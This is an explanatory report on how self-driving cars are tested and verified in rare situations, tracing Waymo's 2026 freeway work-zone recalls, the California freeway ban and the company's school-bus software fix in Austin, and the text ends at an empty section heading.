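# Verifying how self-driving cars behave in rare situations such as work zones

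## Why are work zones hard for self-driving cars, and in what sense are they rare?

Self-driving cars, which are driven by computers, carry taxi passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Alphabet's Waymo, which runs the best-known of these services, had about 3,000 cars and gave over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Most of that driving takes place on roads whose lanes and signs have not changed since the day before. A car's behavior is harder to verify in uncommon situations, because it may follow one row of traffic cones correctly and misread the next. Work zones are stretches of road where temporary signs, cones, barriers or workers change how traffic must move. They are a good place to study how far tests can support claims about situations that were not tested.

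The system under test is an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions without a human having to watch the road. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise throughout. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, distinguishes the two in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), using a scale of levels from the engineering society SAE. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are ADS. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system would not be limited to set conditions. In a work zone, a driver supervising a Level 2 system is supposed to see the cones and correct the software's mistake, whereas nobody inside a driverless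 taxi has that job.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer or a regulator allows the ADS to drive. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard ODDs assume stable lane markings, predictable signs and uniform traffic flow, and that work zones violate all three assumptions. Even if a developer excludes work zones from the ODD, the car must still recognise them to stay out of them, since a crew can close a lane after the car has planned its route.

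### The parts of the system

In Waymo's description of its system, staff map the territory in detail before the car sets off, including lane markers, kerbs, stop signs and crosswalks. On the road, the car works out its position by comparing live sensor data with this map. The data come from lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar builds a 3D picture by timing laser pulses as they bounce off objects. Waymo's Jaguar cars have 29 cameras. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Perception software turns the sensor data into labelled objects, such as a cyclist, a truck or a cone. Prediction software estimates several paths each moving object might take, and planning software then picks the car's lane, speed and steering.

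An error early in the chain can cause errors in later stages. If perception misses two cones in a row of thirteen, the planner receives a row with a gap in it and may plan a path through the gap, even if the planner itself is working correctly.

Some self-driving cars can also get remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer a car's queries or suggest what it should do. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that encounters an unusual arrangement of cones in a work zone and sends a query about which lane they are meant to close. The remote agent can look at the camera feeds, mark a lane as closed, or propose a path. The software keeps control and may reject the advice, and sometimes it stops the car anyway. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in early 2026, or one for every 43 cars.

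Remote agents respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so they can help only when the software detects that something is unclear. If it misreads a closure without detecting any uncertainty, the car sends no request. When a car does pass through a work zone without trouble, this may be partly because an agent helped, which a record of the car's movements alone would not show. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US operators about remote assistance in February 2026, called the agents' role "important and little-understood".

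### One car, one lane closure

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the national manual on signs, signals and markings. The manual's part on work zones, *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), divides a typical zone into four areas: advance warning, transition, activity and termination. Suppose a crew closes the right-hand lane of a freeway with a 65 mph limit, and a driverless car is in that lane.

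The car meets the warning signs first. FHWA recommends three on a freeway, with the farthest 5,140 feet before the closure, which is nearly a mile, or about 54 seconds of driving. The software must read an orange sign, work out whether it applies to the car's road and lane, and decide whether to move left now or later. A parallel road or an exit ramp may have its own signs.

Next comes the transition, where a slanting row of cones, called a taper, pushes traffic out of the lane. For speeds of 45 mph or more the manual gives the length of a merging taper as

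L = W × S,

where L is in feet, W is the width of the closed lane in feet and S is the speed in mph. A 12-foot lane at 65 mph needs at least 780 feet. The gap between cones should be no more than one foot per mph, here 65 feet, so thirteen cones are enough. On a street with a limit of 40 mph or less the formula is L = W × S² / 60. At 30 mph that gives 180 feet and seven cones, 30 feet apart. The two closures mean the same thing and look rather different.

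A freeway car passes the whole taper in about eight seconds. Within that time, and preferably sooner, the software has to treat thirteen separate objects as one continuous edge, even though they are several car lengths apart with nothing physical between them. An arrow board, a panel of flashing yellow lights, normally stands on the shoulder where the taper begins. It can show an arrow, which means drivers should merge, or a caution pattern, which gives no direction. Crews may use the arrow only for a closed lane, not for a lane that shifts sideways. Once the car has worked out that its lane is ending, it must find a space in the next lane among drivers who may not want to let it in.

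In work zones, the cones contradict both the painted lines and the stored map, often by design. FHWA tells crews on long-term jobs to remove lane lines that no longer apply. On shorter jobs, the old lines can stay if cones or other devices emphasise the right path. Removal is also often imperfect, and California's transport department, Caltrans, warns in its *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) that half-removed lines and pavement scars can lead driving software to put the vehicle in the wrong place.

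The software must decide when to follow cones instead of the map. Wind and passing trucks move cones, so a car that always obeyed them would stop in a live lane for a stray one. But a car that needs a lot of confirmation before leaving the mapped lane may drive into the closure while it is still gathering evidence. Grouping the cones is also difficult. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometric method from earlier research that can merge cones on opposite sides of a road into a single boundary, making an open corridor look like a blocked road.

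Waymo (2020) wrote that its perception system can recognise a work zone missing from the map and adjust in real time. In 2026 the company's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Both statements can be true, because a system that recognises some unmapped work zones may still miss others, and its reliability depends on the proportion it recognises.

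The activity area follows the taper. It may begin with an empty buffer, for which the manual suggests 645 feet at this speed, the distance a driver needs to see a hazard and stop. The work space, with its people and machines, comes next. Cones along this straight section may stand 130 feet apart. The car has to stay in the open lane, detect any temporary speed limit, and predict whether a worker beside the cones is about to step backwards or a dump truck is about to pull out.

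The zone ends at an END ROAD WORK sign, which is optional, or at the last temporary device. Without the sign, the software must infer from the absence of cones that the right-hand lane is open again, and it can mistake a long gap between two cones for the end of the zone. Caltrans advises agencies that want to accommodate automated vehicles to consider posting the sign and, for night and bad weather, placing cones closer together or using cones with wider reflective bands.

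### Common as a class, rare one at a time

Work zones in the United States saw about 96,000 crashes and 37,000 injuries in 2022, according to CDC's *Highway Work Zone Safety*. FHWA's *2026 National Work Zone Awareness Week* (2026) reports that deaths fell from 905 in 2023 to 850 in 2024. Of those killed in 2024, 673 were drivers or passengers and 169 were pedestrians or cyclists, including road workers on foot. More than half of the fatal crashes happened at night. Humans drive nearly all of the vehicles in this traffic, so the figures don't measure how an ADS performs. They do show how much harm work-zone crashes cause, and that a car covering enough miles will meet work zones often.

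Researchers routinely place work zones in the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) does this, and describes work zones as a persistent failure mode for commercial driving systems even in 2026. Sahu and colleagues, however, call work zones common. Both descriptions can be right, because they depend on what exactly is being called rare.

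Sometimes the rare thing in a work zone is an object. A system may have encountered ten thousand orange cones but very few water-filled plastic walls. Besides cones, the US manual allows tubular markers, vertical panels, drums, three types of barricade and several other devices, and other countries have their own. Xie and colleagues built more than a hundred 3D models to represent the equipment used under six national or regional standards, which differ even in the colour of temporary lane paint.

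More of the rarity comes from layout. Shoulders become travel lanes, exit ramps move, and traffic crosses to the other carriageway to run beside oncoming vehicles. Ghosh and colleagues show drivers crossing a double yellow line because the work zone required it, a manoeuvre that is forbidden nearly everywhere else. Layouts also change during the work. Xie and colleagues recorded one motorway site twice, about a week apart, and found that the layout had changed slightly. FHWA says its drawings of typical layouts "do not include a layout for every conceivable work situation" and tells crews to adapt them to the site.

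People also behave in work zones in ways they seldom do on an open road. Workers stand in or beside the traffic lane, often facing away from it. Flaggers direct traffic by hand, construction vehicles appear in unusual positions, and other drivers merge at the last moment or stop to let someone in.

Each of these may be familiar on its own, but many combinations are rare, as a rough count shows. Xie and colleagues distinguish six standard layouts, each in a left-handed and a right-handed form, with the view either clear or blocked by a vehicle ahead, which makes 24 kinds of work zone. Sahu and colleagues use nine combinations of daylight and rain, which brings the total to 216. Adding three yes-or-no details (old lane lines still visible, a flagger present, an arrow board present) brings it to 1,728, not counting differences in speed or cone spacing. Ten thousand work zones spread evenly over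 these kinds would give fewer than six of each. Real work zones are not spread evenly, so a few kinds would turn up hundreds of times and many would never turn up.

### The vocabulary of testing

An *edge case* is a situation that is rare or unusual for a particular system and that the system may handle wrongly. For example, a taper in which a truck has flattened three cones in a row is an edge case for software that depends on regular cone spacing, but perhaps not for software that reads the arrow board.

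A *scenario* describes a driving situation, such as "a taper closes the right lane of a freeway at night". A *concrete scenario* fixes every value, such as thirteen cones 65 feet apart, a dry road and a car approaching at 60 mph. A *trial* is one run of the system through one concrete scenario, on the road, on a test track or in simulation. An *encounter* is one meeting between a vehicle and the kind of situation being studied, such as one taxi reaching one taper on a Tuesday night.

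*Failure probability* is the chance that the system behaves unacceptably in one encounter of a stated kind. If a car would enter the closed lane at 2 of every 1,000 night-time tapers, its failure probability for night-time tapers is 0.002. Testers can only estimate this number from trials and encounters. They also need to define "unacceptably", and counting only crashes would be too narrow. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report certain crashes, so a car that drives the length of a closed lane without hitting anything need not appear in those reports.

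*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same trial is repeated under the same conditions. Suppose testers leave the thirteen cones in place and send the car through ten times. Repeatability is high if the car merges at nearly the same point on every run. If it merges nine times and stops in front of the taper once, a single run would have misled them. *Coverage* is the share of relevant situations, by some stated measure, that testing has exercised. Trials in 432 of the 1,728 kinds of work zone counted above would give 25 per cent coverage. The percentage would be lower if wide and narrow cone spacing were counted as separate kinds.

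Engineers also distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification is right for the road. Suppose the specification requires the car to stay out of any lane closed by cones up to 65 feet apart. A developer could verify this with a thousand successful trials. If wind then blows one cone away, leaving a 130-foot gap, the car could drive through it and still meet its specification. More trials at 65 feet would not expose this problem, so the developer would have to notice that cones go missing in real work zones.

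When a safety defect is found in cars already on the road, US law requires the manufacturer to notify NHTSA and correct it. This process is a *recall*, and the correction is the *remedy*. NHTSA treats an ADS, including its software, as motor vehicle equipment, so faulty code can lead to a recall just as a faulty brake can. The remedy for faulty code is usually a software update, which may not require a workshop visit. In June 2026, Waymo reported a recall of 3,871 of its fifth-generation systems because the software might let a vehicle enter a closed freeway work zone. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the report in a letter, which confirms only that Waymo filed its notice. Evidence from the updated cars is needed to determine whether they will stay out of closed work zones.

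## What has gone wrong when driverless cars met real work zones?

The most detailed public record comes from Waymo's cars on American freeways in 2026. Between April and November, they drove into closed lanes or closed stretches of freeway at least 24 times, and in response Waymo repeatedly changed its software or where the cars could drive. Much of the detail is public because a manufacturer that recalls a product in the United States has to tell NHTSA how it found the defect. Waymo's account of the spring incidents is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published.

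Waymo's robotaxi service had been using freeways for about five months when the first incident in the filing occurred. It began using them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, then added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Phoenix in April

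On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway work zone that had been on the road authorities' schedule. Five more such incidents followed on 19 April. The cars' software did not recognise the signs at the ramp, so the failures occurred at the advance-warning stage, before the cars had to interpret any row of cones.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group, began reviewing the six incidents on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them. Waymo gives no more detail. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of self-driving cars, takes "operational mitigations" to mean something like keeping cars out of work zones that are on the map.

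If he is right, the April fix depended on Waymo knowing about a closure before a car reached it. That was reasonable for the Phoenix incidents, since somebody can enter a planned closure in a map ahead of time. The fix would help much less with a closure that was missing from the map, or that began earlier or farther up the road than planned. In those cases, safety would again depend on whether the car itself could recognise the closure.

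### The Bay Area on 18 May

A month later, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes where crews were working. The cars were already on the freeway, so this time there was no ramp sign to miss. They were driving beside a closed lane and entered it between the cones, which on a freeway are far enough apart for a car to fit through easily.

One passenger, Elliot Slade, described such a ride on Highway 101 in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*. He said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, and then "it went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car followed, and an officer shouted at the Waymo to stop. The car eventually exited the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

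In the filing, Waymo says the May incidents happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone. Correcting one of these faults would not correct the other. Suppose traffic ahead is stopping and the right lane is empty because a crew has closed it. A planner that treats the stopping traffic as the greater danger may steer into the empty lane even if perception has labelled every cone correctly. If perception has missed the closure, the planner will treat the lane as open, and changing its priorities would not keep the car out.

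Koopman suspects that the cars were getting around backed-up traffic. Slade's story of the failed merges fits that, but one passenger's account can't establish what the software was doing. The "and/or" also makes it unclear how many of the seven cars had each fault.

It isn't certain how the April fix failed here, because Waymo does not say in the filing whether it knew about the Bay Area closure beforehand, or what the April measures required of a car already travelling alongside a closure. If the closure was on Waymo's map, the measures didn't work as intended; otherwise, the assumption behind them was wrong. Waymo had developed the fix after six incidents at ramps, but the next seven happened elsewhere.

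The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. In a public statement that week, the company said it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume soon (SFist, 2026). A second internal body, the Safety Board, considered the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. The remedy was not ready when Waymo submitted the first version of its report to NHTSA on 17 June, and the description of it was little more than a promise that the cars would perform better in and around freeway work zones.

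### The June remedy

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and had it on every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, before the installation was complete, though the first cars to return may well have had the update already. Passengers seem to have waited longer. *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) puts the return of freeway rides in late July, and *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a reposted news story, gives 29 July in Phoenix as the start. Waymo may have spent the month in between driving on freeways without public riders, but that is a guess.

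The amended filing of 2 July describes the remedy in more detail. Two of the software changes address the two causes by improving the recognition of freeway work zones and giving them more appropriate priority over other hazards. Much of the rest of the remedy is for cars that have already entered a work zone. They slow down when they detect that they may be in one, and they respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work zones better and to let its remote assistance staff do more once a car has entered one.

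So Waymo prudently did not assume that entries would stop altogether. But several of these protections depend on the car recognising the work zone. It slows down, and responds better to the police, "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A car that drives in because it has not recognised the closure may still not recognise it once inside, and then those protections would not activate. How often that happens depends on how much evidence the software needs before it concludes that it "may" be in a work zone, which Waymo hasn't published. A car that recognised the closure but drove in because it misjudged the closure's priority would be much better protected.

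Neither version of the filing contains a test result. Waymo describes what it changed, but not how many closures it tested the new software on, how those closures differed, or how many times the cars still entered them. Readers in July had to wait for evidence from the road to learn whether the remedy worked.

### October and November

Waymo reported in a second recall, numbered 26E086, that its cars had entered closed freeway lanes eleven more times between 1 October and 9 November. Eight of these entries, between 1 October and 6 November, involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to Wilkins (2026), who quotes from the filing in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

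The count in the November recall begins on 1 October, and the published accounts of that recall do not indicate whether any cars entered closed lanes between 25 June and 30 September. The June remedy may have worked for three months until cars met a new situation. Cars may also have entered closed lanes during the summer, in incidents outside the period Waymo reviewed. The public record does not show which happened.

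The June remedy may have missed some lane closures because they did not look like work zones. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a summary of the November recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that the cars misrecognised lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The June recall covered freeway work zones, while the November one covers closed freeway lanes, which is a wider class. A patrol car parked across a lane after a crash closes it without any of the signs and tapers of a work zone, so software that is better at recognising work zones would not necessarily recognise that closure. The summary does not break down the eight incidents by type of closure, so it is unclear how many of them this explains.

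On 6 November Waymo added another restriction, narrowing the operational design domain to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. On 9 November three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones. Infobae (2026) reports that there were no collisions or injuries.

Like the April measures, this fix depended on somebody predicting where the closures would be. The company had to know which roads and hours to exclude, and on 9 November it had not excluded enough of them. The stated aim was to reduce exposure, and three entries in three days are compatible with a real reduction. But the cars entered lanes closed with cones, which the June software had supposedly been improved to recognise. The software failed when the restriction let cars reach those lanes, and the widening from work zones to closed lanes does not explain these three failures.

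Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and by the 11th all the affected cars had an interim remedy, according to Tiền Phong.

### The California ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from driverless operation on every freeway in the state on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones, even after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban stays until Waymo satisfies the DMV that its corrections work. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo also halted driverless freeway rides in its other markets, while continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

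The DMV cited two incidents. In one, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Popa and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) both date this to 5 November. The recall lists three cars entering coned-off lanes on 9 November, and KQED, writing on the 17th, placed the Burlingame incident in the previous week, which fits the 9th but not the 5th. If these are the same three cars, the incident behind the ban happened despite the restriction of 6 November. If they aren't, the Burlingame cars presumably belong to the earlier eight. The total is eleven either way.

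The other incident, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, involved no cones. Highway patrol cars were running a traffic break, and a Waymo tried to overtake them. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a clear stretch of road ahead, where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California, and his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The closure moves with the patrol cars, so it has no fixed edge for the software to detect. If the Waymo had got past, it would have been heading at freeway speed towards people who believed the road was empty.

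Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, the company's whole driverless fleet according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A day after the filing, Waymo said it was still working on the remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Tiền Phong's account of 2 December mentions only the interim remedy.

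Keeping the cars off freeways is the only measure in this sequence that does not depend on recognising a closure or predicting where it will be. The cars only need to tell freeways from streets, which they can do using the stored map. But this does not fix the underlying fault, and Waymo's cars still make over half a million trips a week on surface streets, where crews also put out cones.

The other recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, which flaggers also do in work zones. In May, a Waymo stopped correctly at an officer's signal. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the road ahead cleared, the car set off, though the officer had not waved it on, and collided with another vehicle. The software had recognized the signal but did not retain it once the officer was out of sight. A dump truck could hide a flagger in the same way. Waymo finished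 installing the remedy for this recall on 6 November.

### No collisions, and no denominator

None of the 24 closed-lane entries led to a collision or an injury. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports this for the thirteen in April and May, and The Straits Times attributes the claim about the later ones to Waymo. The cars may be good at avoiding people and machines even when they are somewhere they should not be, as Hogan thinks, but 24 entries are too few to show this. If one entry in twenty ended in a collision, and the entries were independent, there would still be a 29 per cent chance of seeing 24 without any.

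The 24 failures probably weren't independent. Fifteen of them happened on three days: 19 April, 18 May and 9 November. Waymo's cars run closely related software and often use the same roads, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. It isn't clear from the filing whether all seven cars on 18 May met the same closure. If they did, engineers can learn about only one unusual arrangement of cones from those seven failures, and a fix for that arrangement would look like seven successes.

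Nobody outside Waymo can work out how likely its cars are to enter a closed freeway lane, because the company has not published how many freeway closures they met. In May, according to SFist, Waymo said its cars safely navigate work zones more than 10,000 times each day. At 10,000 a day, they would have had 400,000 work-zone encounters over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, and the eleven incidents would amount to one closed-lane entry for every 36,000 encounters. But the 10,000 covers work zones of every kind, and a trench beside a quiet street does little to test whether a car will stay out of a closed freeway lane. If one encounter in a hundred involved a freeway closure, the rate was about one entry in 360 closures, and if it was one in a thousand, the rate was about one in 36.

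For the same reason, the counts don't show whether the June remedy helped. There were thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October, but the cars may have met more freeway closures in the later period. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and by the autumn it had opened freeways in Austin. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo also enlarged its California service area in August. If the cars were meeting three times as many freeway closures per day by October, the remedy had cut the failure probability by nearly three-quarters. If they were meeting the same number per day, the cut was about a fifth, which could easily be due to chance.

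### "Quick fixes"

Koopman wrote his criticism in June, after the first recall and before the autumn incidents. He mainly criticises Waymo for keeping its cars in service after a quick fix it believed had handled the problem, and then having more incidents. He counts the freeway case as the third of its kind, after stopped school buses and flooded roads. He argues that a company that put safety first would have taken its cars out of service and investigated after the single incident of 11 April. He is also sceptical of operational restrictions in general, because they require a company to track real-world hazards in real time, and those hazards can still take it by surprise.

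He then asks Waymo what has changed that should make anyone believe in the next quick fix, whether it has applied others that the public doesn't know about, and whether it reports them to NHTSA. He also speculates that the fixes may be hard to get right because of a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which engineers train a single system to go from sensor data to driving decisions. It can be difficult to correct one behaviour in such a system without disturbing others.

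Waymo's public statements are more general. In June it said it had "identified an area of improvement" around freeway work zones and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it made changes, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Wilkins quotes a November statement in which a spokesperson called the two new recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and said the data confirm that Waymo is making roads safer. Potter reports that the company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and that it relies on figures showing a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes and an 82 per cent reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers.

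Koopman's complaint would stand even if those crash figures were entirely right. They are averages over all of Waymo's passenger driving, nearly all of which involves no closed freeway lane, so a high probability of failure at such closures would barely change them. The word "isolated" is harder to accept, because the incidents came in groups of five, seven and three. It could be fair relative to the number of closures the cars handled properly, but Waymo would need to publish that number.

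Koopman's case also has weaknesses. He notes that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, but concedes that this is a correlation. According to the filing, Waymo's committee met the day after the 19 April incidents and again the day after the 18 May incidents, and restricted freeway driving both times. It is unclear whether it would have gone on to a recall without the passenger's video.

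The speed of the fixes may also be the wrong thing to object to. "Quick" suits the April mitigations and the restriction of 6 November, but it suits the June remedy less well, since Waymo spent four weeks looking for root causes between halting freeway driving and first installing the fix. Entries happened again after that fix too. Taking longer was therefore not enough, and his question about validation, meaning what Waymo checked before it sent the cars back, seems to matter more than his complaint about speed. The autumn incidents make that question much more pressing than it was when he asked it.

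### Other cars, other cones

Besides driving into a closure, a driverless car can fail at a work zone by getting stuck and blocking traffic. In May 2021, a driverless Waymo minivan in Chandler, Arizona, got stuck at an intersection where orange cones blocked a lane. *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic* (Hawkins, 2021) reports that the company sent a roadside crew to fetch it. When the crew arrived, the minivan drove off, then pulled over and completely blocked a three-lane road. Joel Johnson filmed the incident from inside the minivan.

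The Chandler car was too cautious around cones, and the Bay Area cars were not cautious enough. Tuning the software to get past stray cones makes cars more likely to enter closed lanes, and correcting for that makes them more likely to get stuck again. A count of closed-lane entries would miss the Chandler incident, because a car that doesn't move can't enter a closed lane.

Other companies' cars have also had trouble at roadworks, not just Waymo's. In August 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into wet concrete in San Francisco. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car, had a fatal crash near roadworks in China while using driver assistance. The Xiaomi case differs from the others because a human driver was responsible for supervising the car. Crashes of this kind depend partly on how much warning the software gives and how quickly the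 driver reacts.

Cruise's one incident and Waymo's 24 can't show which company was better at work zones unless we also know how many work zones each company's cars encountered. Suppose company A's cars enter 11 closed lanes in 40,000 encounters with closures, and company B's enter 2 in 1,000. B has far fewer incidents, but its cars fail about seven times as often per encounter. A company whose operational design domain excludes freeways will never have a freeway incident, however poorly its software handles tapers.

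The incidents also become public in different ways. We know about the Chandler incident because someone in the car was filming, and about most of Waymo's freeway entries because the company listed them in recall filings. A competitor that had the same incidents but decided they were not a safety defect and filed nothing would appear to have a clean record. NHTSA's standing order is about crashes, so it would not necessarily reveal those incidents. A fair ranking of the companies would require each one's number of encounters with comparable closures, and a single definition of failure that counted both cars that drive in and cars that won't move.

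## Did other software fixes hold once the cars were back on the road?

School buses offer a better check on Waymo's software fixes than freeway work zones do, because people outside the company are counting the failures. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, is extended. In most places, oncoming drivers must stop too, unless a barrier or median divides the road. The school district in Austin, Texas, has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024 to record vehicles that pass illegally. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars kept passing stopped buses. They continued to do so through the winter, though apparently less often, and Waymo reports no citations since March 2026.

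### How a courtesy rule made stopped cars set off

Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it wrote itself, like the freeway filings. It designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is usually sensible, since a car blocking a city bus ought to move. The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. Then a release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next.

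After that release, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, estimate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing and children might still have been crossing. Waymo does not say what was wrong with the new predictions. The software may have predicted more often that the bus would pull away, which would make a car waiting near it look like an obstacle, but that is a guess.

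Both pieces of software may have looked sound on their own. The new prediction method may well have done better in ordinary traffic, and a car tested in front of a school bus in July would probably have remained stopped. Trials of one release are therefore weak evidence about the next, even if engineers have not changed the part that deals with buses.

The first event Waymo traced to this fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. The company found it through its own monitoring rather than a citation. In October its engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often and identified the cause. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. In the new software, staying still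 for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The release also included other changes to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, which Waymo does not describe.

### What the validated fix achieved

According to the filing, installation began after "successful validation", but Waymo doesn't give the number of trials, list the scenarios or define success. The first installations came only six days after the committee's decision, although testing could have started earlier in October. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company usually combines simulation, real-world driving and closed-course tests, and uses twelve methods to judge the system against internal acceptance criteria. For this fix, that could mean anything from a few dozen simulated bus stops to thousands.

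Even a thorough validation would naturally have focused on the fault the engineers had found. They could have tested repeatedly that a stopped car stays stopped when the software estimates that it is blocking a bus. A fix can succeed in every such test while cars still pass buses for some other reason.

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) soon concluded that the fix wasn't working, but the violations it counted are weak evidence of that. In a letter to Waymo, the district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had written to assure the district that software updates were in place. That assurance was premature, because Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations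 involving Waymo vehicles*, so all five cars may still have been running the old software.

The later violations matter more. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January. Travis Pickford, the school district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets by early March. That makes about six violations in nearly four months, after 19 in the first three months of school. School holidays explain part of the drop, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped buses its cars met in either period. Still, the drop is large enough that the update probably helped.

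In December, Peña went further and told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025) that the update had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers". That is a low standard, since Ekbatani puts illegal passes in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, or perhaps 2,500 over the school weeks between mid-November and early March. Waymo's six passes in that period would be about one in 400 of those. Whether Peña was right about Austin depends on whether Waymo's cars made up more than about one in 400 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus there. Waymo has not published that share.

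Pickford instead compared the cars with human drivers, who he said tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". This is a little unfair, since the 25 tickets went to a whole fleet, which meets far more school buses than any one driver does. But he is right that there is a difference, because a ticket may change how a person drives within days, while the fleet changes only when Waymo finds a cause and updates the software.

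### Four hours in a car park

In early December, when every Waymo car already had the update, the district lent the company a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport department and provided the buses, told Ekbatani that the purpose was "to further test the software", and that his staff did whatever Waymo's people asked.

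In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson describes what appears to be the same session differently, as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" with the district. Pickford also told The Texas Tribune that Waymo had collected data on the buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to their signals.

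The transport department probably mistook a data-collection session for a test. The session may have been both, because a car that records a bus's lights can run its driving software at the same time, letting engineers check whether the software labels the lights correctly. But none of these accounts gives a number of runs, a standard for passing or a result. The session also can't have been part of the validation mentioned in the recall filing, because Waymo had completed that validation a month earlier.

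"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. The session may still have been useful. If Waymo wanted recordings to improve later software, the benefit would come only with a later release.

Even if the session in the car park had been a test and the cars had behaved perfectly, the results would have revealed much less about the fault in the recall than about whether the software recognises the different lights and stop arms on seven makes of bus. The fault depended on what the software predicted other vehicles would do, and an empty car park has no traffic queuing behind the bus and no ambulance trying to get through.

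Fifty good runs would also be weak evidence that the fix worked. If Waymo's cars were meeting 300 stopped buses a week in Austin that autumn, 1.5 violations a week would mean they failed 0.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, the old, faulty software would have had a 78 per cent chance of completing fifty runs without a violation, even in a car park that reproduced the street exactly.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

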